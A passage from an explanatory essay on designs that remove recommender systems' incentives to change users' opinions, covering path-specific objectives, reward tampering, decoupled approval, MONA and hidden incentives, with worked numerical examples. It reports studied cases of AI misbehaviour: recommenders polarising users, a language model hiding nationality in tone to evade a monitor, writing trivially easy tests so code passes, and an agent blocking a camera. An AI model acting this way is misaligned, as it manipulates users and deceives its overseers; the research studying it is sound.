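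The method models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the state at each step depends only on the state and action just before it. The state has a robust part *S* and a delicate part *Z*. To get *G*′, the method deletes the arrows from current and later actions to the delicate states that follow them, and the arrows from robust states to later delicate states. The second deletion is needed because actions can also affect delicate states indirectly, through robust ones. A post might leave someone's opinion unchanged today but get him to open the app more often, and a month of heavy use might then change it. The arrows out of the delicate state stay in place, so opinions still affect clicks and the system can still respond to what its users think.

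Their Proposition 1 shows that the objective has a simple form. Apart from a constant, it equals

*U*<sub>π, **Z**<sub>*ā*</sub>, *a*</sub>(ε)

which is the total utility when the agent takes action *a*, follows π afterwards, and the delicate variables have the values **Z**<sub>*ā*</sub> that they would have had under the default action. So one computes the return as usual, with the default values filled in for the delicate variables.

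The proof relies on the deletions, which leave no path from the action to any delicate variable. Any function that takes a delicate variable as input therefore receives the default value, and all other functions work normally. The constant is the utility of the default action. It is the same whichever action the agent considers, so it doesn't affect the choice. By the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, the lack of a path also rules out an instrumental control incentive on the delicate variables.

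The incentive must be determined from *G*′ rather than the original graph, because an agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective maximises ordinary return in the modified model. The path from posts to opinions still exists in the real world, so posts still change people's minds.

Farquhar and colleagues say that one can interpret the resulting agent as not intending to affect the delicate state. They count an agent's influence on a state as intentional if the agent has an incentive to influence that state. This definition is cruder than the tests of intention described earlier. But it is usually enough for a designer who wants to remove the intention, because Ward and colleagues proved that cutting the path rules out the intention as well as the incentive.

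The method can also be applied to things other than opinions. *Human Control* (2023), for instance, treats a scheme for shutdown as a special case of the method. The scheme is meant to stop an agent from influencing whether people tell it to shut down, and it blocks the path from the agent's action to the shutdown instruction.

### Scoring a post

For a recommender, the calculation goes as follows:

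1. Draw the causal graph and mark the user's opinions as delicate.
2. Choose a default, such as showing neutral posts.
3. Starting from the user as he or she is now, forecast the opinions that would develop under the default. The forecast must not depend on the post under consideration.
4. Take one candidate post and work out the clicks it would bring, now and later, letting it affect everything except opinions. Wherever the calculation needs an opinion, use the forecast from step 3.
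5. Do the same for the other candidates, and train the system to prefer the post with the highest score.
6. Before the next recommendation, observe the user again and start a new forecast from there.

In the ten-user example, with the neutral post as the default, the calculation uses the neutral post's 0.45 later clicks for both posts, so they differ only in immediate clicks.

| | Immediate clicks | Later clicks, with default opinions | Path-specific score | Ordinary score |
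|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative post | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Neutral post | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The ordinary recommender shows the provocative post, while the path-specific one shows the neutral post. As a result, the path-specific recommender gets 0.15 fewer clicks per user, and seven people keep opinions they would otherwise have lost.

A path-specific objective doesn't always change which post the system chooses. If the provocative post brought 0.6 immediate clicks, it would still have the higher score, and the system would polarise the same seven people as a side effect.

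### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The agent can go the long way round and arrive late, or take a short path along a river. A person is standing in the way on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
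|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Person stays in the river, reward 0 |

The standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay where he is, in which case the short path would earn nothing, even after barging. It therefore takes the long path and gets 1.

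The path-specific agent scores 1 and the standard agent scores 10, but the reward leaves out the harm of pushing people into rivers, which the designers care about. In a case this simple, they could have included it. With a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent's behaviour would be worth 10 − 11 = −1, while the path-specific agent's would still be worth 1. The path-specific agent gets the better result without the designers having to specify that penalty, which is useful when the delicate state is a person's politics and nobody can agree on what the penalty should be.

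Suppose the agent is clumsy and takes a random action one time in ten. Occasionally it will knock the person into the river by accident. At its next decision it sees the person in the river and assumes that he will stay there. The short path is now worth 10, so the agent takes it. The clumsy agent's average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. An agent that refused the short path even after an accident would do worse, because the accident and the long path total −11 + 1 = −10, while the accident and the short path total −11 + 10 = −1.

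So the agent ignores how its actions could change the delicate state in future, but responds to the state's current value. If a user became more radical after losing his job, a recommender with the same objective would show him posts that suit his new opinions. It would do the same if posts it had recommended had made him more radical, because each forecast starts from his current state and ignores what caused it.

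If the agent assumes that the person will stay on the path whatever it does, barging first and then taking the long path earns 0 + 1 = 1, the same as taking the long path immediately. The objective therefore removes the agent's incentive to barge but doesn't discourage barging. Any small penalty for delay would make taking the long path immediately the better choice. The melting ice-cream in the story suggests such a penalty, but the table doesn't include one.

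### Forecasting what users would have thought

The score depends on a forecast of how the delicate state would have developed, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make it.

The most principled approach is to choose a default policy that one trusts and simulate what would happen to users under it. This requires a good simulation of the whole system. The recommender uses the default policy only to forecast opinions and never follows it, so the policy doesn't have to be good at getting clicks. A feed that shows the newest posts first might be enough.

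If such a simulation isn't available, the designers can assume a rule for how opinions drift from one step to the next, but they then need to know how people's tastes tend to develop when nobody is trying to change them. In their simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grows slightly at every step.

The crudest option is to record the user's present opinions and assume that they won't change. The ice-cream problem uses this version, which makes sense if one expects little change anyway. In the simulated recommender, all three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences by similar amounts, though the default policy slowed it slightly more than the other two.

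However the forecast is made, it must not depend on anything the current action influences. If it used tomorrow's browsing history, for example, the system could raise its score by changing that history, so the incentive would return. The forecast also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that training converges would then no longer apply. Forecasting opinions under the system's actual behaviour would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning.

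For the ten users, the choice between the three methods doesn't affect which post scores higher. Suppose nobody is polarised at the start. If the designers assume that opinions won't change, the provocative post scores 0.70 and the neutral one 0.90. If they assume that three people in ten will become polarised, the scores are 0.85 and 1.05. The neutral post always scores 0.20 higher because, in this example, a polarised user's later clicks are the same whichever post came first, so changing the forecast adds the same amount to both scores.

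### A default that changes the choice

The forecast matters more if people with different opinions also like different posts. Suppose the recommender settles on a diet of provocative or neutral posts for each user, and that its reward depends on how often the user clicks on them once his or her opinions have had time to change. The ten people are as before, so eight end up polarised on the provocative diet and one on the neutral diet. The click probabilities are now:

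| | Polarised user | Moderate user |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative posts | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Neutral posts | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An ordinary recommender compares 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the provocative diet with 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.48 for the neutral one, and makes people polarised. With a path-specific objective, the result depends on the default:

| Default | Share of users polarised under it | Score of provocative posts | Score of neutral posts |
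|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral posts | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| A coin toss for each user | 0.45 | 0.515 | 0.41 |
| Provocative posts | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

With a neutral default, the system assumes that nine in ten users will be moderates, who prefer neutral posts. With a provocative default, it assumes that eight in ten will be polarised whatever it shows them, so it shows them the provocative posts that polarised users prefer. It has no incentive to change anyone's opinion, but for seven in ten users the assumption comes true only because the system shows them provocative posts.

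An operator could easily end up in this position. A company would naturally use its existing feed as the default, since it has plenty of data on how people develop under that feed. If the feed has been optimized for clicks for years, the path-specific objective might recommend more of the same. A random default seems more neutral but can have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues used a uniformly random policy as the default in their simulated recommender. With the numbers above, the two diets tie when the default gives provocative posts to one user in three, and the provocative diet wins when the share is higher, as it would be with a coin toss.

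Farquhar and colleagues ask for a *trustworthy* default policy, which rules out the worst cases. Designers don't have to rank opinions, but to decide which policy deserves trust, they still have to judge what would be an acceptable way for people's opinions to develop.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

Even with a default, the designers have to estimate what a user would do after seeing one post if he held the opinions that another post would have given him. Pearl, following earlier work by James Robins and Sander Greenland, explains that no experiment can measure this directly because it would require treating the same person twice. Once a user has seen the provocative post, the designers can't find out what he would have thought after seeing the neutral one instead.

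For a single step, averages can get round the problem. One group of users sees the neutral post, and the designers record what share of them becomes polarised. Another group sees the provocative post, and the designers record how much polarised and moderate users in that group click. Combining the two gives

0.30 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.75

which is the right score for the provocative post. The shares 0.1 and 0.9 come from the first group and the clicks from the second. The method works as long as no unrecorded factor affects both opinions and clicks. If lonely people were easier to polarise and also clicked more for reasons of their own, the combined figure would be wrong.

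Over several steps, even this can fail. Pearl had noticed that the effect in his four-variable example could not be estimated from data even when each variable's background factors were independent of the others', and he left it to his readers to find out which path-specific effects could be. Four years later, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, gave the answer. Experiments can't determine the effect if there is a variable with three properties:

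- an open path leads to it from the action;
- an open path leads from it to the outcome;
- a blocked path also leads from it to the outcome.

If no such variable exists, and the background factors are independent, experiments do determine the effect. (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* restates this condition with a stray "no", which turns it into its opposite.)

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes his story, it takes the value it would have with the action along one path and the value it would have without the action along another. In Pearl's example, the witness is mood, which takes its new value when it affects opinion and its old value when it affects clicks. In a feed, any robust state that affects both opinions and later clicks is also a recanting witness, because the path-specific objective blocks its influence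 on opinions but not on clicks.

A small case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a post determines whether a user takes to opening the app every day. Daily use makes people polarised, and only daily users who are polarised click later on. The designers treat daily use as robust and opinion as delicate. Consider two populations of three people each, adapted from the counterexample in the proof by Avin and colleagues:

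| | Daily user after the neutral post? | Daily user after the provocative post? |
|---|---|---|
| Population A, first person | No | Yes |
| Population A, second person | Yes | No |
| Population A, third person | Yes | No |
| Population B, first person | Yes | Yes |
| Population B, second person | Yes | No |
| Population B, third person | No | No |

In both populations, two-thirds of people become daily users after the neutral post and one-third after the provocative post, so no experiment, however large, could distinguish the populations.

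We now score the provocative post with the neutral post as the default. A person counts as clicking later if the provocative post would make him a daily user and the neutral post would have left him polarised, which means he must be a daily user after both posts. Nobody in population A meets this condition, so the provocative post gets 0 later clicks there. In population B the first person meets it, so the post gets 1/3. The neutral post gets 2/3 in both populations. If the provocative post also brings 0.5 more immediate clicks than the neutral one, it scores lower in population A (0.50 against 0.67) and higher in population B (0.83 against 0.67). The right choice therefore depends on how each person would respond to both posts, which the experiments can't reveal.

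Experiments do narrow the range. Since only one person in three is a daily user after the provocative post, its later clicks can't exceed 1/3. If its advantage in immediate clicks were smaller than 1/3, the neutral post would score higher in either population, and the designers could choose it without knowing which population they had. Farquhar and colleagues mention that such bounds are possible but don't develop the idea.

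Avin and colleagues' original example concerns AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. One might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never taken it. Experiments can't answer this, because pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through painkiller use.

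Statisticians have not solved this problem without extra assumptions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) repeats the result that independent background factors are not enough to identify a path-specific effect if there is a recanting witness. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still says that such effects generally cannot be identified without stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

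One option is to settle for a narrower effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value. In the example above, the arrow from the post to daily use would have to carry both "provocative" and "neutral". Two recent papers on medical statistics avoid this conflict by excluding every path through the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes how this makes the remaining effect identifiable under assumptions including that certain variables are independent across hypothetical worlds. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) uses proxy variables to estimate a similar effect when some common causes are unmeasured.

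A platform could also treat daily use as delicate. The recommender would then get no reward for turning people into daily users, even if they came back because the recommendations were good. This is a real drawback for a company, though some users might not mind.

### Running the same user twice

This problem doesn't arise in a simulation, because the designers wrote the functions and can fix the random numbers, which serve as the background variables. They can run a simulated user with the default post and record the opinions that develop. They can then rerun the same user with the same random numbers and a different post, replacing the opinions that would develop with the recorded ones. In the small case above, the designers would know which population they had because they would have created it themselves.

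The answer is exact for the simulated users, but for real users it is no more accurate than the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates will sometimes be inaccurate, but point out that every version still removes the incentive, because none contains a path from the action to the delicate state. A system with a bad forecast may choose the wrong posts, as the one with the provocative default did, but it gains nothing in the calculation by making people's opinions differ from the forecast. That guarantee seems worthwhile, since designers can check that the path is missing much more easily than they can check a forecast of what a million people would have thought.

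The guarantee holds only for the graph that the designers have drawn, which may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues admit that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. For example, if the graph has no node for anger, posts may still get clicks by making people angry even after the designers cut the path through opinion.

The designers also have to observe the delicate state, at least in part, because the forecast starts from the user's present opinions. In a simulation, they can read these directly. A real platform has only clicks, watch time and perhaps occasional surveys, and as Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate with an example of two students, people with identical click histories can have different interests. Farquhar and colleagues extend their proofs to states that the agent can't fully observe, but someone still has to know the hidden part to compute the score.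 They suggest that the designer could know it, which is realistic in a simulation but much less so for real users' private beliefs.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their simulated recommender, for example, they treat users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the platform as robust, on the grounds that a service may fairly try to win loyalty by being good. But a user who is loyal because the recommendations are excellent and one who can't stop scrolling would look the same in that model, and the system would earn reward for producing either.

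## Other designs that stop rewarding changed preferences

Designers who use a path-specific objective have to forecast what users would have thought under some default. Everitt and colleagues had already proposed a simpler design. It rewards the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts based on the user's original preferences, rather than for real clicks.

### Predicted clicks

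In the graph of this design, posts still change users' opinions, but no arrow runs from the changed opinions to the reward, which depends only on the posts and the model of the original opinions. By the theorem on instrumental control incentives, the recommender therefore has no incentive to influence users' opinions. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to search for posts that suit the user.

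Suppose none of the ten users is polarised at the start. An accurate model of them predicts 0.70 clicks for the provocative post and 0.90 for the neutral one. A path-specific objective gives the same scores if the designers assume that opinions won't change. Farquhar and colleagues treat the two designs as equivalent.

Everitt and colleagues require the model to predict whether the *original* user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own. This is difficult on a live platform because many of the people in the click records have used the feed for years, so their reaction to a post partly reflects what they saw before it. The operator could test single posts on new users, but their tastes may differ from everyone else's.

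### An influence missing from the graph

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens if designers ignore this condition, and partly corrects earlier work by Everitt, one of its co-authors. Engineers commonly build a click model by fitting it to past user data. If people had reacted differently to what they saw, the data would be different, and so would the model's predictions.

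Suppose a platform's records list the first post each user saw and all the clicks that followed. In the ten-user example, users who saw the provocative post average 1.10 clicks and those who saw the neutral post average 0.95. A model fitted to these records predicts the same numbers, so a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks shows the provocative post. Its reward is fixed once it picks the post, so the reward doesn't increase if the next user becomes polarised. But the prediction is high only because the provocative post polarised earlier users.

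If the provocative post had swayed nobody, the only polarised person would be the one who would have become polarised whichever post they saw. The records would then show 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 clicks for the provocative post and 0.95 for the neutral one. The model would learn those numbers, and the recommender would show the neutral post. Its policy therefore depends on how posts change opinions, even though the graph shows no incentive to change them.

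Kenton and colleagues take this dependence as a sign that the system influences people in a goal-directed way. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would choose by a different rule once its choices had different consequences. To show such dependence, they use a *mechanised causal graph*, which gives every variable a second node, called its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to its inputs. The mechanism for opinion is how users react to posts, for predicted clicks it is the fitted model, and for the decision it is the recommender's policy. An arrow runs from one mechanism to another if changing the first would change the second with all other mechanisms held fixed.

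Their introductory example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips on ice and goes the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so the mouse learns to go right. If someone reverses the odds and the mouse has enough trials to notice, it learns to go left. An arrow therefore runs from the mechanism for finding cheese to the mouse's policy. Moving the cheese in a single trial wouldn't reveal this, because the mouse would have no chance to adapt.

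A trained recommender whose settings no longer change can't adapt to users who react differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent. The corresponding experiment is to retrain the recommender on such users and see whether its policy changes, which is close to the test Kasirzadeh and Evans use for exploited user tampering.

When engineers fit the click model to past data, the mechanised graph has an arrow to the click model from the way users react to posts, and another from the click model to the policy. If the model really describes the original user, the first arrow is missing. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it which system the designers have built. Kenton and colleagues think Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind the system whose model describes the original user.

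### When to trust the graph

The actor-critic system described earlier, in which a critic scores the actor's choices, raises a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues report that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned incentive analysis in 2019 because of an apparently reasonable graph that treats only the critic as an agent. The graph shows no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, although the system is trying to influence both in any ordinary sense.

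The mechanised graph shows that the single-agent definition of an incentive doesn't apply here, which is what went wrong, because the actor and the critic appear in it as two agents with different goals. Kenton and colleagues say that someone would need to develop a definition for several agents. If we instead draw a coarser graph that treats the actor and critic as one agent pursuing reward, the incentive to influence the world reappears. Likewise, if we treat the fitted click model and the recommender as one system pursuing clicks, the path from posts through opinion to clicks returns.

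Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only if no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming arrow. This is often a reasonable assumption. Air temperature, for instance, depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however high its towns are. A rule that counts clicks also stays the same however users behave. But a reward from a model fitted to users' behaviour breaks the condition. Before relying on the graph, an engineer should therefore check whether any part of the rule that computes the reward would have been different if users had reacted differently to the posts.

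A path-specific objective can also violate the condition. In the example with two diets, a recommender with a provocative default forecasts that eight in ten users will be polarised. If provocative posts stopped swaying people, that forecast would fall to one in ten, and the recommender would switch to neutral posts. Its policy therefore adapts to how people are influenced, although it gains nothing by influencing them. It seems wrong to say that this recommender is trying to polarise anyone, since it only chooses posts to suit the opinions it predicts. Such adaptation is therefore a reason to investigate a system, but it doesn't establish what the system is aiming at.

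### Ignoring a channel

Jessica Taylor proposed a more general design in a 2016 post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which formalises an idea of Chris Olah's. Let *A* be the system's action, *B* the channel whose effects it should ignore, and *C* the outcome it cares about. In a recommender, these would be posts, opinions and clicks. If *d* and *d*′ are two ways of choosing actions, possibly at random, Taylor defines

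*v*<sub>*d*</sub>(*d*′) = E[*U*(*C*)]

where *B* follows from an action drawn from *d*, while *C* follows from that *B* and a separate action drawn from *d*′. A way of choosing *d* is optimal if no alternative *d*′ has a higher value of *v*<sub>*d*</sub> than *d* itself. In other words, the system takes the opinions that its usual behaviour produces as given, and asks whether different posts would get more clicks from people with those opinions.

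The system's own behaviour serves as the default, so no outside default is needed. But this can make bad behaviour self-supporting. In the example with two diets, both diets pass Taylor's test, because each produces mostly people who prefer it. A mixture that gives provocative posts to one user in three also passes. The rule gives no reason to choose one of these over another.

Taylor's own example has the opposite problem. An AI system can shut down immediately, press its shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips, or destroy the button and make nine. If it makes ten, someone presses the button. If nobody presses the button, the system's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If the button has been pressed, its utility is 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and 0 for either paperclip option.

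No single action passes the test. If the system makes ten paperclips, someone presses the button, and shutting down immediately would have been better. If it shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button, and making ten paperclips would have been better. The only solution is to choose between the two at random. With even odds, the system calculates that each action is worth 5, but it actually gets 0 every time, because each action leads to the button state in which that action is worthless.

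A reader commenting on the post described another difficulty. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the button gets pressed, and the system sees the result before it acts. The rule still uses the overall odds of a press, so the system ignores the result. Similarly, a recommender that saw a user join a vegetarian group would still assume that the user has an average chance of becoming vegetarian. The path-specific objective mostly avoids this problem because it starts each forecast from the user's current state.

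### Fixing the reward function

Researchers developed two related designs to address *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the process that determines its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, and distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A recommender that learns its objective from its users' tastes raises a similar problem, because it can change those tastes and so change how its recommendations are later judged.

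Under *current reward function* optimisation, the system evaluates future outcomes by the reward function it has now. A robot that could reprogram itself to get a million points for standing still would evaluate this plan by its existing program, which gives no points for standing still, so the plan would offer no benefit. With a *counterfactual reward function*, the system instead evaluates outcomes by the function that would have existed if it had followed some default policy. Farquhar and colleagues group this with a 2020 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which the reward depends on what would have happened if the system had not acted.

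Under either design, a recommender would gain nothing by changing a user's tastes, but the two designs treat changes from other causes differently. In the earlier example, a user is becoming a vegetarian because of her friends. A recommender that uses her current tastes would plan next month's recipes for someone who likes steak. One that uses counterfactual tastes would plan for a vegetarian, because she would have become one under the default feed as well.

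Farquhar and colleagues point out that this work on reward tampering assumes that the reward function can't directly influence the rest of the environment. That is plausible for a few lines of code on a protected computer, but much less so for a person's tastes, which affect when she opens the app, what she posts and whom she talks to.

### Asking about a different action

A system can also learn from people's approval of its actions. If an agent asks for feedback on the action it has just taken, and that action corrupts the feedback, the agent may learn to repeat it because of the corrupted rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes an agent that takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it draws separately. A corrupting action may then inflate the other action's rating, but it doesn't improve its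 own.

For example, a feed might show someone an alarming video and then ask whether they would like to see a cookery programme. If the video has put them in a mood to say yes to anything, the cookery programme gets a higher rating. A post's influence on the user therefore doesn't affect the post's own rating. This works only if the post shifts the user's answers by the same amount whichever item the feed asks about. An alarming video might make people want more alarming videos in particular, and a feed that often asked about such videos would then learn to show more of them.

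Farquhar and colleagues treat most of these designs as special cases of their own objective. Each replaces some delicate state with a value that the current action can't influence. They also count context swapping, which moves recommenders between groups of users during training, as a special case.

| Design | Delicate state | Value the score uses instead | Difference from the general method |
|---|---|---|---|
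| Predicted clicks | User's preferences | Preferences at the start | Takes the reward from a learned model |
| Taylor's channel | Any chosen quantity | What a natural decision would produce | Mostly covers single decisions, with no separate robust state |
| Current reward function | Reward function | The function as it is now | Assumes the function doesn't directly affect other states |
| Counterfactual reward function | Reward function | The function under a default policy | Makes the same assumption |
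| Decoupled approval | Process that produces the reward | Feedback on another action from the same policy | Uses the policy in training as its own default |
| Context swapping | Not marked off explicitly | A different group of users | Reuses the groups, so it only weakens the incentive |

The comparison shows that designers who choose one of these methods also choose a default, even if they don't realize it. But the equivalence in the first row holds only if the click model describes users as they originally were. If engineers fit the model to everything that past users did, the recommender is again optimizing for something close to real clicks.

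### Looking one step ahead

Short-horizon, or myopic, optimisation, which isn't in the table, removes the incentive to influence anything beyond the next step. Designers don't have to decide which parts of the user are delicate or predict what users would otherwise have thought. But this method also removes the incentive to make legitimate recommendations whose benefits come later, such as a series that becomes engaging only after three episodes.

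*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which also has Sebastian Farquhar as first author, is meant to recover some of that foresight. Besides the immediate reward, each action receives an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can therefore learn to take a step with distant benefits, but only if the overseer can see how it would help. An editor might approve the slow first episode of a good series, but should not approve a provocative post whose only merit is that it will make people easier to please next month.

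The researchers compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small tasks, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. The task closest to the recommender's problem involved loan applications. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

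Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. Its summary for a Welsh teacher described a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while its summary for an English teacher with identical finances emphasised how little disposable income she had left. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model also did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

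This is good evidence that the model coordinated its two steps, but weaker evidence that it did so to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still used tone instead. They suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

In the second task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but very easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on separate, more thorough tests. The third task was a simple grid game in which a camera ended the episode once a block had fallen into a hole. A one-step agent pushed in one block, while agents that planned further ahead learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in a second block.

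### Where the approval comes from

*MONA* treats the predicted-clicks recommender as a special case with no reward from the environment, only the overseer's approval. On this reading, the click model is the overseer. Another result from the loan task is directly relevant to the objection by Kenton and colleagues. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task. The agent still optimised only one step ahead, but it went back to signalling nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to the signal and made more profitable decisions.

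A click model fitted to past outcomes could fail in the same way. It would give polarising posts high approval because such posts have worked before, and the short horizon wouldn't prevent this. More capable forecasters wouldn't necessarily help. The researchers imagine using a prediction market to supply approval in the loan task. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the signal was cheating. For a recommender, approval should therefore come from someone's judgement of whether a post is worth showing, rather than from a forecast of next month's watch time.

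Even then, if users themselves give the approval after seeing a post, a post that flatters or angers them into a high rating still earns reward. Decoupled approval addresses this more directly. MONA's overseer may also fail to recognise unfamiliar but excellent choices. The researchers' example is a famous move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that top players at first took for a blunder. A MONA system would have had little chance of learning it. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would probably be enough.

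None of their experiments involved a recommender. There seems to be no published work from 2025 or 2026 that applies or extends path-specific objectives themselves in recommenders or assistants, although some may exist under another name. Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objectives only in simulation, and none of the papers discussed here reports a company using one on real users.

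## What recommenders do in experiments

An experiment on recommenders might show that people's preferences change in response to what they see, that a system learns to change them, or that a different objective reduces the change. Most published experiments use simulated users, whose preferences change according to a rule the researchers wrote. These experiments can show what a system learns and how its objective affects that, but only studies of real people can show how much a feed changes their preferences.

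### Hidden incentives

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate by learning more about its users or by having users who are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner starts to benefit from the second. Users can become easier to predict because individuals change or because different people use the system. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, which would make its recommender look more accurate without changing anyone's mind.

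The term "auto-induced distributional shift" refers to any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. Such a change can be desirable. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to make its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid them.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* from a learner if the learner would not pick up the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would. The two are hard to tell apart in a realistic system, because a learner may fail to act on a revealed incentive if it lacks data or capacity. The researchers therefore designed tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly act on any revealed incentive.

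In one test, the learner repeatedly guesses two numbers drawn at random from bell curves centred on zero. The best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the variance of the other drops to zero in the next round, which makes it trivial to predict. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes the other number's variance from the error in the next. A learner that guesses above 0.5 fails the test because it has made the task easier instead of getting better at it.

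Ordinary gradient descent passes because it adjusts each guess to reduce the present error, without counting the benefit in the next round. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They used it only to tune the learning rate, and judged each learner by its error in the last round of the interval. Learners then often failed. Any learner whose guess had risen above 0.5 had an easier number to predict in the judged round, so selection could favour it.

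The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting always gives a higher reward in the present round, while cooperating raises the rewards in the next one. The researchers set the agent to maximise only its present reward, so it should defect every time. Some agents learned to cooperate anyway, both under population-based training and under Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Designs that depend on a system looking only one step ahead therefore can't rely on setting the weight of future rewards to zero.

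The ten-user example shows how selection can favour long-term results even when the learners don't plan ahead. A recommender trained on immediate clicks shows the neutral post, which gets 0.5 against 0.3 for the provocative post. Suppose the operator runs two copies, one of which happens to favour the provocative post, and later keeps whichever has had more clicks in total. The copy that favours the provocative post wins by 1.10 to 0.95. Russell described this process in his endnote about A/B tests.

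### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated feed in which users grow more interested in the topics they see. Recommenders that went through population-based training changed users' interests earlier, faster and further than recommenders that didn't. They also changed the user base more at the same level of accuracy. Accuracy has to be held equal because a more accurate recommender might change users more simply by showing them more of what they like. Every recommender in this simulation changes its users to some extent because of how the simulation is built, so the evidence that a system has learned to change them is the extra change produced by population-based training.

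As a remedy, the researchers proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that changes the users in one copy moves to another before it can benefit from the change. If there are more copies than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection. Context swapping worked in both simple tests, but not in the simulated feed.

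*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers an explanation. The method reuses the same groups of users, which only weakens the incentive, but it also lets the groups become less alike over time, so a learner is soon dealing with users who no longer resemble the ones it left.

When Farquhar and colleagues ran the method themselves, it limited preference drift at first, because a recommender learns slowly when its users change at every step. But the variety of users also kept the recommender from fitting any one group too closely. It became more accurate, showed people their favourite topics more often, and eventually caused more drift than a recommender with no swapping.

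### Polarise first, profit later

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that does plan ahead. It makes thirty recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. Five kinds of user start with different chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
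| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a partisan user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises, up to a maximum of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation. They trained the recommender with a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. A more powerful deep-learning version might have learned a harmless policy by chance, leaving it unclear whether a polarising one was better.

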